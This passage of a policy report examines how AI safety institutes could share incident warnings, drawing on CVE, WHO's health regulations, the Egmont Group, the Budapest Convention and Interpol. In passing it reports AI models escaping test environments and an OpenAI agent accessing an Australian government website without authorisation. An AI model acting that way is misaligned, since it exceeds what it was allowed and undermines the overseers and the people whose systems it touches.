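- Members of the catalogue's board announced the **CVE Foundation**, a nonprofit meant to free the programme from dependence on a single government sponsor.
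- Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, CIRCL, started **GCVE**, in which approved organisations choose their own numbers without asking a central office for a block. Existing CVE numbers remain valid within it.
- The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the **European Vulnerability Database** in May 2025. An EU law of 2022 had already required one, so the crisis made it more relevant but did not cause it.

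CVE, the original catalogue, remains the main one. Its extension was due to end in March 2026, but it was still recording new flaws that November. CISA's September 2026 plan for better records suggests that the agency still sets the catalogue's direction. Users have more sources than they did in 2025, but the European database and GCVE both take many of their records from CVE. If CVE stopped, they could keep the old records and number new flaws, but they would lose their largest source of records.

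AI safety institutes could copy the numbering idea before they build any hub. Each institute would use its own prefix, so Singapore's fourteenth incident of 2026 would be "SG-2026-014", and no central office would have to issue the numbers. Two institutes might still give the same incident different numbers, so somebody would need to keep a list of which numbers match. If that person were away for a month, the list would go out of date, but every institute could still report incidents.

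### Preparing for a failure

The simplest safeguard is a second route that members agree on in advance. They also have to agree when to use it, because a sender can't easily tell whether the hub has failed or is just slow. For example, the sender could contact the other institutes directly if the hub hasn't acknowledged an urgent warning within an hour. The second route should use a different provider and, if possible, funding from a different government. Originators also need to give separate permission for sharing information through it, or legal restrictions will block the warning even though the connection works.

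Copies held by members protect the records if the hub fails, but ten full copies would also create ten places for a leak. If each copy had an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids most of this risk. The hub encrypts its archive, gives every member a copy, and splits the key into ten parts, one for each member. Any four parts can rebuild the key, but three reveal nothing about it. If each part has an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance that four or more leak is about 1 in 33,000. The members could still open the archive if the hub and six institutes disappeared. However, four institutes must respond before anyone can open it, so this method suits old records better than urgent warnings.

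A hub's funding also needs to come from independent sources. If ten governments split the costs equally, losing one leaves 90% of the budget, but if one government pays half, its withdrawal could halve the staff. Staggered end dates would keep the funding contracts from all expiring on the same day, and a reserve worth six months of costs would give members time to find another funder. A promise of a year's notice is less dependable, since a government in a hurry to leave may ignore it.

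These arrangements can fail if nobody has practised them. In a useful drill, the hub would go silent for a day without warning, and one institute would try to send a harmless test finding to the other nine by the second route. The organisers would record how many received it and how long it took, and would probably find a few phone numbers that no longer worked. Anthropic reportedly had less than 90 minutes in June 2026, which is too little time to start looking for the right number.

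The institutes should hold a separate rehearsal for the loss of a source. They could assume that UK AISI will have no early access for 40 days and decide who tests a new model on the day it becomes public, with which tools, and in which languages. According to Minval Politika, the Financial Times reported in August that the UK Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models. Woodward and Rogoyski would put that risk on national risk registers, where a minister has to assign someone to deal with it. Countries that rely on British findings could add a second entry for the risk that the UK has none to share.

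## How have public health, finance and policing combined hubs with direct links?

Public health officials, financial investigators and police have decades of experience sharing warnings across borders. All three combine a central body with direct links, but the centre's role differs. In public health, the World Health Organization (WHO) assesses reports and decides which to pass on. In finance, the centre mainly supplies a secure platform and common rules. Police forces use both kinds of centre.

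| System | What the centre does | What countries can send one another directly | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Checks reports of outbreaks and relays some of them | Warnings to any other country's contact point | Notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event |
| Egmont Group (finance) | Provides a secure platform and rules for sharing | Information about individual cases | Reply promptly, normally within about a month |
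| Budapest Convention (cybercrime) | Keeps a list of contact points | Requests to preserve electronic evidence | Be reachable at all hours |
| Interpol | Runs a secure network and checks international notices | Messages and alerts to chosen countries | No general limit |

### How WHO passes on a warning

The International Health Regulations are binding rules that cover almost every country. Each country must have a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The UK's is the UK Health Security Agency, which also leads the British assessment of an event, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. A report normally goes through four steps:

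1. **The country assesses the event.** It has 48 hours to do so, as Almiron (2023), in *International Health Regulations (IHR) Operational processes*, explains. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If two answers are "yes", the country must notify WHO. A few diseases, such as smallpox and wild polio, always count.
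2. **The focal point notifies WHO.** It has 24 hours from the end of the assessment.
3. **WHO checks the report.** It may ask for more details and must offer to help assess the danger.
4. **WHO informs other countries.** It posts the event on a confidential website that only focal points can read, and publishes a notice about some events.

WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* in effect give countries originator control over their notifications, but this control lapses when the danger to others is high enough. WHO generally can't show a country's notification to other countries unless the country agrees. The exceptions include a declared international emergency, confirmed spread across borders, and a country that lacks the capacity to contain the disease. In those cases WHO must consult the country but does not need its consent.

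WHO can also act on news reports, rumours and information from other countries. It then asks the country concerned to verify the report, and the country has 24 hours to reply with whatever it knows.

This scanning produces far more material than WHO passes on. According to Almiron, staff scan 60,000 pieces of information in an average month and find about 1,000 relevant signals, which lead to 35 new events. They post 10 events on the confidential site and publish notices about 5. Between 10 and 50 people help produce and clear each public notice, so the confidential site is better suited to urgent warnings.

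### How late are the reports?

*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) covers 232 outbreaks between 2017 and 2019. African governments took a median of 3 days to notify WHO after national authorities learned of an outbreak. The rules allow two days to assess an event and one to report it, so the median notification just met the combined limit. But a quarter of the notifications took nine days or more.

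The median time governments took to tell WHO about an outbreak after detecting it also rose, from 1 day in 2017 to 4 in 2019, while the median time to detect an outbreak fell from 14 days to 4. WHO therefore probably heard of outbreaks sooner overall. Governments may have waited longer because they had less evidence when they noticed an outbreak early and wanted to be surer before telling anyone.

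More recent figures look better, but they measure how quickly outbreaks are reported within a country, which gives little indication of how quickly WHO hears of them. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) found that in 2024 African health workers reported 73.5% of 83 outbreaks to authorities in their own country within a day.

Countries also reply late when WHO asks about a rumour, despite a binding deadline of 24 hours. Almiron reports that 66% of replies in 2022 arrived within 24 to 48 hours. In the Americas, focal points answered only 81 of 168 requests (48%) within 48 hours between June 2017 and May 2022.

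According to a survey that WHO (2023) summarises, focal points often need approval from ministries outside health before they can contact WHO, and many have too few staff or lose them quickly. A trade or tourism ministry may worry about what a warning will cost. Laboratories also cause delays. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* notes that WHO's verification of an outbreak generally requires both laboratory confirmation and the consent of national authorities.

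An AI safety institute could face the same problem if its contact point needed approval from a ministry that was seeking investment from the developer. Letting a duty officer send a short warning without that approval would avoid this.

### Ebola in 2026

An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and Uganda severely tested the system in 2026. Most of the dates below come from *The Ebola outbreak started weeks ago, officials say* (Magome, 2026).

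| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | The first known patient, a health worker in the city of Bunia, falls ill |
| 30 April | Field tests for the most common Ebola virus are negative |
| 5 May | WHO hears of an unknown illness with many deaths in Mongbwalu, a mining town |
| 11 May | A man who has travelled from the DRC enters a hospital in Kampala, Uganda's capital |
| 14 May | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learns of the outbreak; the man in Kampala dies |
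| 15 May | A laboratory identifies the rare Bundibugyo virus, and the DRC declares an outbreak |
| 17 May | WHO declares an international emergency |

WHO learned of the illness 11 days after the first known patient fell ill, and the public learned of it 10 days later. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 65 suspected deaths. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) calculates that this was five times the size of the West African outbreak when officials announced it in 2014.

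Much of the delay came from testing. Local laboratories could detect only the common virus, so health workers had to send samples across a conflict zone to Kinshasa. Faster communication between governments would not have identified the virus sooner.

WHO waited for the laboratory result before making a public announcement, but it already had some useful information. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) reports that four health workers died within four days. A confidential message that an unidentified illness was killing health workers near the Ugandan border might have led the hospital in Kampala to isolate its patient on arrival. Ugandan authorities tested him for the virus only after his death. The public accounts don't say whether WHO sent such a message.

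Direct links did not give the United States early warning of an Ebola outbreak in the DRC. The CDC had about 25 people in its office there but learned of the outbreak only a day before the public did, according to Michigan Public's *This Ebola outbreak raises questions about when it all began* (2026). Demetre Daskalakis, a former senior CDC official, recalled that the agency used to be among the first to get a call. The US had since withdrawn from WHO, closed its aid mission in the DRC and cut the CDC's staff. The CDC blamed difficult conditions in the area, and nobody has shown how much each factor contributed.

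WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, answered American criticism by saying "we don't replace the country's work, we only support them" (Becker's Hospital Review, *WHO responds to criticism over Ebola response*). WHO can relay only what a country has noticed, and cannot enter a country to investigate without its agreement. A hub for AI incidents would likewise depend on institutes and developers to notice incidents and agree to investigations.

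By 24 November the DRC had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Tribune Online's *Ebola* (2026). This is the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. The late start made containment harder, but so did later attacks on health services and missed pay. WHO verified at least 94 attacks, and Khaleej Times' *Africa CDC says Ebola outbreak still out of control* (2026) reports that some health workers had gone unpaid for months. The death toll is therefore a poor measure of how well the warning system worked.

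### COVID-19 and the amended rules

WHO first learned of the COVID-19 outbreak from an informal source. On 31 December 2019, its staff saw a media report about pneumonia in Wuhan on ProMED, a public website that tracks outbreaks, and then asked China to verify it. China supplied information on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit.

WHO's committee of outside experts met on 22 January 2020, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 30 January. Helen Clark, who co-chaired an independent review, said in Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* that many countries then did little, even though this was the highest alert the rules allowed. Relaying the warning faster would not have helped governments that ignored it.

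In 2024, WHO's members agreed to amend the Regulations. The new text took effect on 19 September 2025 and applies to 182 of the 196 parties, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. Four changes affect how information moves:

- Each country must have a National IHR Authority to coordinate its work under the rules. It may be the same office as the focal point.
- A country that isn't sure whether it must report an event "should" now consult WHO. The old text said "may".
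- If a country refuses WHO's offer to help assess an event, WHO "should" tell other countries what it knows when the risk is large enough. Here too, the old text said "may".
- WHO can declare a "pandemic emergency", a new level above the international emergency.

The amendments kept the 24-hour deadlines, and a country that misses them still faces no penalty. The change to WHO's own role could matter more, because WHO officials who share information against a government's wishes can now cite a rule under which they should do so. But the rule does not require them to share, and WHO still has to take that government's views into account.

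Director-General Tedros acted faster in 2026 than WHO had in 2020. He consulted the health ministers of both countries, then declared the Ebola emergency two days after the public announcement. He was the first director-general to declare an emergency before the committee met (WHO, 2026), and the committee agreed with him two days later. He judged that the outbreak did not reach the new level of pandemic emergency.

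### Finance: a shared platform without a central reader

Banks in most countries must report suspicious payments to a financial intelligence unit, a government office that analyses the reports and passes useful ones to investigators. More than 170 of these units belong to the Egmont Group, which began in 1995. The group has a secretariat in Canada, four working groups, eight regional groups and a training centre. Its stated purpose is to support cooperation among the units (Egmont Group, 2026), and the secretariat doesn't handle their cases.

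Suppose a bank in Singapore reports payments from a Canadian company that seems to do no business. Singapore's financial intelligence unit asks Canada's about the company over the Egmont Secure Web, an encrypted, members-only messaging system. Canada's unit searches its records and replies directly. Singapore's analysts may use the answer to understand the case, but they need Canada's consent before giving it to the police or using it for another purpose. This consent requirement is a form of originator control, and every member applies it under the same published principles.

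Under the Egmont Group's rules, each country's financial intelligence unit sorts its own reports of suspicious activity and contacts another unit only when a case calls for it, so most reports stay out of the international system. FinCEN, the American unit, received about 4.6 million reports in its 2023 financial year. A central body that tried to read every country's reports would soon have a long backlog.

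Replies still take time, often because the recipient has to search for the answer. Egmont's guidance suggests about a month as the normal limit. A 2024 EU directive is much stricter. From July 2027, units in the EU will have five working days to answer a request if they already have the information or can look it up directly, and one working day in urgent cases. A limit that depends on whether the recipient already has the answer would also suit AI safety institutes, which could send an existing test result within a day but might need weeks to run a new test.

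Governments also check one another's performance. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering, sends assessors to each country and publishes grades for 11 outcomes, one of which is international cooperation. A country that handles other countries' requests badly risks a poor public grade, even if no court can punish it. AI safety institutes could similarly publish how many requests each received and how many it answered on time, without revealing what the requests were about.

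Fast exchange doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on the information. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that investigators followed up only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports in the EU. Counting the messages sent would have made the system look much more effective.

The Egmont Group can also remove a member that doesn't protect secrets. In July 2017 it suspended Nigeria's unit, citing concerns about leaks and the unit's lack of independence from the country's anti-corruption agency. Nigeria passed a law to make the unit independent, and the group lifted the suspension in September 2018. The threat of removal worked because Nigeria's unit needed information from the others. It would have less effect on an AI safety institute that was the main source of findings for the other institutes.

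A drawback of this design is that if ten units each ask about a different company in the same criminal network, no central analyst sees all ten requests. FIU.net, a separate system for units in the EU, partly solves this with a tool that compares disguised lists of names and reveals only the matches. AI safety institutes could compare account names or internet addresses from different incidents this way. The method would work less well for jailbreaks, since two users can describe the same trick in different words.

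Europol took over FIU.net in 2016, but in December 2019 the EU's data protection supervisor found that Europol had no legal basis for processing the system's data. The European Commission took over the hosting in 2021. Institutes that want a shared platform would need to check that its host is legally allowed to carry their material, even if the host's staff never read it.

### Policing: contact points for cybercrime

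The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, has about 80 parties. Each must have a contact point available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. An investigator in Japan who traces an attack to a server in France can ask Japan's contact point to call France's, which can order or arrange for the data to be preserved before someone deletes it.

France must preserve the data for at least 60 days, without handing it over, to give Japan time to make a formal request for it. Once France has received the request, it keeps the data until it decides whether to disclose it. In 2014 the committee of the treaty's parties found that formal requests typically took between 6 and 24 months, and that investigators abandoned many of them. The contact points can act quickly because preserving data is a small request that a country can agree to without a full legal review. A second protocol, opened for signature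 in 2022, provides for faster disclosure in emergencies.

The treaty also lets a country share information that nobody has asked for, and attach conditions such as confidentiality. If French police notice that criminals are about to attack a Japanese hospital, they may warn Japan, but the treaty doesn't require them to.

AI safety institutes could adopt the request to preserve evidence. After an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, a European institute could ask CAISI to request that the developer keep its logs while lawyers decided who could read them. CAISI couldn't force the developer to agree, but the developer would have little reason to refuse, since agreeing would reveal no trade secrets.

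### Policing: Interpol and the misuse of a central channel

Interpol connects police in 196 countries through a secure network called I-24/7, which it introduced in 2003. Each country has a National Central Bureau that links its police to the network. A bureau can message one country, several or all of them. It can also search shared databases, such as the one for stolen passports.

A country that wants others to help find and arrest a suspect can have its Interpol bureau ask the organization's headquarters in Lyon to publish a red notice, which goes to every member. The bureau can instead send a "diffusion", a similar request that goes straight to the countries it chooses. Diffusions arrive sooner, but Interpol has traditionally checked them only after they have gone out, whereas it checks red notices before any member receives them.

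Some governments have used Interpol's notices and diffusions to pursue political opponents, although its constitution forbids it to take on political cases. In November 2018, Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia, because of a red notice that Bahrain had requested. Interpol's policy didn't allow a red notice against a refugee at the request of the country he had fled. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held al-Araibi until February 2019.

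In response, Interpol set up a team of lawyers, police officers and analysts in 2016 to review requests for red notices before publication. New rules in 2017 strengthened the independent commission that hears complaints and can order Interpol to delete a person's data. The al-Araibi case came after both reforms, so they reduced the risk of misuse but did not remove it. Careful checking is hard because there are so many requests, with about 12,000 new red notices in 2023.

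After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Interpol stopped Russia's bureau from sending diffusions directly to other countries and required it to send them to headquarters for checking first. Russia remained a member, and other countries kept their direct links. A network can therefore route one untrusted member's messages through a hub without changing how the others communicate, although this also delays that member's legitimate requests.

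Institutes could also misuse AI warnings. One might exaggerate a flaw in a foreign model to help a company at home, and nine governments might then tell their hospitals to stop using the model. Requiring every warning to name its sender and describe the evidence would make this harder. Any correction would have to reach the hospitals as well as the institutes, because withdrawing a warning does not always undo its effects, as when al-Araibi stayed in detention after Interpol had withdrawn its notice.

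### What AI safety institutes could copy

A list of contact points is the easiest arrangement to copy. WHO gives every country the others' contact details, and countries must keep their own up to date and confirm them each year. With ten members, the Network would need a list of ten duty officers and someone to call each number occasionally. Members could use the list with or without a hub.

Institutes could also copy the Regulations' rule that countries must, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours when infected travellers or contaminated goods reveal a danger abroad. Under an AI equivalent, the country where harm appears would report it. When an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government website without authorisation, for example, Australia could have alerted the other members without waiting for the US or OpenAI to act.

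A hub for AI incidents would need to be free, as WHO is, to use informal sources as well as formal notifications from its members. A hub that accepted only formal notifications would at first have missed the DseWiki and RubyGems cases, which outside researchers uncovered.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Outbreaks can start almost anywhere. Impouma and colleagues recorded them in 41 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region over three years. Each country wants to hear about its neighbours' outbreaks, so it has a reason to report its own. By contrast, most leading AI developers are in the US, so Kenya can offer little in return for an American test result on an unreleased model. It has more to offer on incidents, since people use the same models in both countries and harm may appear in either one first.

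Public health has faced a milder version of this imbalance. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with WHO because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The dispute led to a 2011 deal under which companies that use the shared samples contribute money and a share of their products. The Network might likewise have to offer its main suppliers of information something they want, such as tests in languages their own staff don't speak.

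Commercial secrecy is also a bigger obstacle to sharing information about AI than about disease. A doctor can test a patient for a virus without a company's permission. Governments have economic reasons to hide an outbreak, but they can usually describe the symptoms without revealing anyone's product plans. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. They want developers to expand trusted channels to governments and to build crisis coordination into existing industry bodies.

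Finance also handles commercial secrets, but it has legal tools that AI safety institutes mostly lack. Banks must keep records and report suspicious payments, and international standards protect them from being sued over reports they make in good faith. AI companies, by contrast, can choose whether to give institutes early access to their models. If institutes copied Egmont's platform without similar legal duties, they could send messages securely but might have little information to share.

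No treaty requires AI safety institutes to notify each other of anything. Health officials have such a duty and often miss their deadlines, so a treaty wouldn't guarantee prompt warnings. But the health treaty does give WHO the right to ask a government a question and expect an answer. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on binding rules for advanced AI before a crisis. They argue that the US sees no reason to limit its industry and that China can't accept outside access to its models' weights.

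Those obstacles apply more strongly to limits on AI development than to a duty to warn, which would not require anyone to hand over weights. Governments have agreed on such a duty quickly before, adopting a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in advance so that governments can adopt them soon after an AI crisis. In the meantime, they want direct contacts between experts and a formal crisis role for AI safety institutes.

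Lastly, governments have not agreed on which AI events should trigger a warning. Health officials can use four standard questions to decide whether to report an event, and a laboratory can usually confirm their suspicions. There is no comparable test to show that a model deceived its developer. Members could start with a short list of events that always require a warning, as the Regulations do with smallpox. A good first entry would be the theft of a dangerous model's weights, which is one of the immediate triggers that Gomez and colleagues propose.

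## Who would run a hub, and who would be admitted?

If members agreed on a list of events that always require a warning, someone would have to keep the list up to date and receive warnings as they came in. The choice of host affects how much governments and developers trust the arrangement, and the admission rules determine which countries get the warnings.

### Three possible homes

Shortly before the Network's first meeting in November 2024, The Future Society recommended a central secretariat and described three ways to house one. Its summary in the OECD's *Safer together* gives the benefits and drawbacks of each.

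| Model | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Members take turns, as in the G7 | Spreads work and influence; each host brings its own expertise | Priorities shift with each host; knowledge goes missing at each handover |
| One country hosts it permanently, as with the World Bank | Stable leadership and long-term plans; uses the host's existing offices and contacts | The host may dominate, or seem to, which could put other countries off |
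| An intergovernmental organisation hosts it, such as the UN or the OECD | Reaches countries without institutes; legal immunity; shared funding, for example in proportion to GDP | Slow procedures; less attention to the most advanced AI; harder for developers to share information or models |

The Future Society envisaged a coordinating office whose duties would include organising meetings, admitting members and raising money, but not relaying confidential findings. Such an office can move every year at little risk. If the host also relayed findings, a different government's staff would be able to read them each year, and after ten years all ten members would have had access. A developer that trusted only nine of them might refuse to take part.

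Legal immunity would be more useful to a hub than to a coordinating office. Companies fear that a court will order them to hand over an honest incident report, and a court generally can't demand files from an international organisation that has immunity. But the company would still have its own copy of the report, which would also need protection under national law.

If members funded the hub in proportion to GDP, it would depend heavily on the US, which produces nearly half of the Network members' combined output and so would pay nearly half of the budget. Equal shares would avoid this but would charge Kenya as much as the US. A cap on any one member's share would be a reasonable compromise.

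### An American chair, then a British coordinator

The Network has tried a loose form of rotation and has run into both drawbacks listed in the table. The week the US institute became the first chair, the trade association SIIA noted that the institute's future was unclear. The members then left the chair undecided for about five months and narrowed the Network's focus to measurement when the UK took over.

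Rotation was not the only cause, since the US institute also changed course under a new administration. A permanent secretariat in Washington would probably have done the same, because a fixed host still depends on its government's interest in the subject.

The months without a chair also did little visible damage. Members scheduled their largest joint test for that period, and Singapore and the UK led it. Research can continue this way for months, but if an institute had needed to send an urgent warning, nobody would have had the job of receiving it.

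The UK has the strongest practical case to be a permanent host. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a comparison of the institutes, lists a budget of £100 million for the UK institute, with funding secured until 2030, and $10 million for the US institute in 2024/25. Relaying reports doesn't require early access to models, so UK AISI could have passed on other institutes' findings even while the US government was blocking UK AISI's own access. However, the UK AISI staff best qualified to judge reports are also the ones who test models. When a powerful new model was released, they would be busy testing it just as reports about it started to arrive.

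In a 2024 paper for the think tank IAPS, Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested a mix of permanent and rotating seats. The institutes with the most experience, then the British and American ones, would form a small permanent core, and one to three other members would join them for fixed terms. The researchers wanted the secretariat to support cooperation without becoming a separate centre of power. Permanent seats would have preserved knowledge from one term to the next, but one of the two permanent institutes would have changed its purpose within a year. Members could limit that risk by reviewing the permanent seats every few years.

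Using an existing organisation would save time. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded from case studies of past crises that governments do best when they can build on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Their publisher, the think tank Chatham House, mentions two bodies that could act without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents. The Board would suit a market crash set off by AI trading agents, but its members are mostly central banks, finance ministries and financial regulators, which would be poorly placed to assess a jailbreak.

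### Three tiers of members

Adan, Guest and Araujo also proposed that the Network admit more countries and organisations but give them different rights.

| Tier | Who belongs | What they may see and decide | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or equivalent | All shared resources; full votes; may lead working groups | Help run the Network, for example by hosting meetings |
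| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is at an early stage | Selected resources; may join working groups and follow decisions, but not vote | Take part in working groups and share relevant information |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities, companies | Selected resources; may join particular projects | Expert advice |

Applied strictly, these criteria would have demoted some of the founders. Australia was still setting up its institute in May 2026, so it would have spent at least the first year and a half as an associate. The three researchers acknowledge that some countries may be disappointed by their formal status.

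They wanted the institutes to begin with direct exchanges. A more established Network could later have an information clearing house, a central body that would handle exchanges between members under agreed rules. They pointed to the financial intelligence units as a model for secure exchange and credited the Financial Action Task Force for it, though the Egmont Group runs the units' secure platform.

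Even core members would not see everything through this clearing house. Adan, Guest and Araujo advised against asking developers to give the whole Network early access to models. Such access would let more institutes run tests and spare companies from dealing with each one separately. But leaked technical details could help others build dangerous systems, and developers may prefer to choose which institutes to trust, especially since some, like the EU AI Office, can regulate them. The researchers also think companies share information with the British and American governments partly because those governments could put pressure on them, while the Network has no comparable influence.

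They suggested sharing methods of testing national security risks with an even narrower circle, perhaps only institutes whose countries already share intelligence and have secure facilities. If that meant the Five Eyes countries, four of the ten members would qualify, and France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the EU would be core members without access to some of the most important methods.

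Companies would join only as observers, in working groups that needed their expertise. They could help standardise test methods, for example, but would have no say in the Network's priorities. To take part, they would also have to keep their earlier voluntary safety commitments, which would give them a reason to honour those commitments.

### The view from the lower tiers

An associate would have to share information but would have no vote on which resources it received in return, even though its people would face the same risks as everyone else. In the router example, if institute D belonged to an associate country, households there would own the same vulnerable routers as households in B and C, but the members might not choose to share the warning with associates.

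Demand for a seat extends beyond the current membership. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed a joint call for control of advanced AI. Eight of those countries are not represented in the Network, either directly or through the EU: Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

The Atlantic Council's July 2026 article *Want AI you can trust?* argues that institutions in a few countries develop, evaluate and govern many of the most influential models, while the societies that use them have little influence over the standards. Evaluation methods from a few countries may also miss how a model behaves in other languages and settings, as the Network's multilingual tests showed.

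Singapore would be a core member, but its minister Josephine Teo made a similar point at a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), she said that small states rely on technology from elsewhere and don't always get to set the rules. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank added that countries with little technical capacity struggle to foresee new threats and need to learn from governments and companies that are further ahead.

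Security is still a reason to limit the number of recipients. If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking a finding, as in the earlier illustration, sending it to 30 countries instead of nine raises the chance of at least one leak from 17% to 45%. The members could reduce the harm from a leak by sending two versions. Every country with a contact point would learn which routers were at risk and how to protect them, while only the core members would learn the five questions that make the trick work.

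### Should China be admitted?

Chinese developers produce many of the best open-weight models, and they have had incidents of their own. *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), an August entry in the OECD's monitor, names the Chinese company Moonshot alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as developers whose models had escaped test environments. The monitor used AI to generate this summary from news coverage, so the details need checking, but a warning system that excluded China could easily miss such a case.

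Institutes elsewhere can test Chinese open-weight models without help from Beijing, but they can't get information on their own about unreleased Chinese models or about incidents that only Chinese authorities know of. The benefit of admitting China depends on whether it would share this information, which membership alone would not oblige it to do.

The main argument against admitting China is that its developers or hackers could use what it learned, especially testers' techniques for getting the most out of a model. The American government is especially wary. Its AI Action Plan listed the influence of Chinese companies among its complaints about international AI efforts, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. If the United States left the Network in protest, the other members would lose an established partner and gain one that might share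 very little.

IAPS's tiers allow several compromises. China could become an associate, much as Britain invited Chinese officials to some meetings at Bletchley Park but not to others. If members did not want the Chinese government in the Network, they could admit particular institutions as observers. Adan, Guest and Araujo mention Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and the Shanghai AI Lab, which built a widely used testing platform. They also suggest the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, which tests models but is part of a government ministry. Short projects would be a cautious start, because any difficulties would end with the project.

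Some senior Chinese scientists support international limits on AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, and Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed a statement calling for bans on AI systems that copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks autonomously. They don't speak for their government, so their support is better evidence that Chinese observers would contribute to a hub than that Beijing would share incident reports.

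Members could also warn China of dangers without admitting it to the hub. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, so rivals can accept a duty to warn each other. But a software flaw is harder to announce safely than a radioactive cloud, because any government that learns of the flaw can exploit it before others have fixed it. Members might therefore have to wait for a fix before warning China, or tell it only how to protect its systems without describing the flaw.

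### What is a hub worth without American findings?

The United States is already a member, but it has shown little interest in a stronger international body. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Earlier that month Canadian prime minister Mark Carney had urged the US, China and France to work with Canada on regulation (Yeni Şafak, *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*). Carney had also discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders.

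If CAISI withheld its findings, a hub would have little information to share about unreleased models. UK AISI would be the main remaining source, and its access depends partly on the US government. The hub would lose much less on test methods, since nine members completed the 2025 test of AI agents without the US.

The hub might learn from incident reports that something had happened, but not why. American developers must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, and victims and researchers outside the US can report what they notice, but the logs that explain an incident would mostly remain with companies in California.

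Developers could partly fill the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a declaration in Paris in November 2026 that promises early warnings, although the American government did not sign it. That government can still limit what they share, as it showed in June when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

The US could also stay in the Network, receive other members' findings and share none of its own. The others might respond by sharing less with CAISI, but that would be a weak threat, since CAISI has its own agreements with leading developers. Withholding findings could also backfire, because developers need to hear about flaws in their models to fix them. A more useful precaution would be to let willing members start a hub without unanimous consent, so that the US could not prevent them from warning one another. The US could join later.

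### The proposals of 2026

Four proposals from 2026 would give an international body some role in handling AI incidents, but none describes in detail how warnings would be shared.

| Proposal | Backers | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| OECD response centre, February | OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann, as a possible later step | Coordinating alerts between governments and developers |
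| Call for Control, September | 30 countries and the EU by early November | Shared reporting of serious incidents; perhaps a new international institution |
| Scientists' letter, October | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | A body that sets containment standards and keeps a register of incidents |
| Paris Call, November | 6 countries, 10 companies and 4 civil society groups | Early warnings, a public collection of test results, and a study of a new cooperation mechanism |

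Asked whether governments should build an international incident response centre, Cormann called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical piece of safety infrastructure. He said the common reporting framework could in time develop into such a centre. It would protect companies from legal and commercial penalties for reports they made in good faith.

The OECD could build on the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, under which 25 organisations in nine countries had already reported on how they manage AI risks, according to Cormann. But those reports describe company practices in general terms, and developers can prepare them over months. Handling urgent alerts would require staff on duty at all hours. The OECD also couldn't stop a state like California from suing a company over an incident, so its members would have to provide the legal protection. Two members of the Network,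 Singapore and Kenya, do not belong to the OECD, although Singapore co-chairs the Global Partnership on AI, which works with the OECD.

The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. It also calls for mandatory testing before release. Convening states is slower than relaying a warning, so it would suit a decision about a new class of models better than a response to a newly discovered jailbreak. The first signatories included five of the Network's members: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. The total later reached 30 countries, according to The Future Society, which advised governments to begin by agreeing on rules that others can verify.

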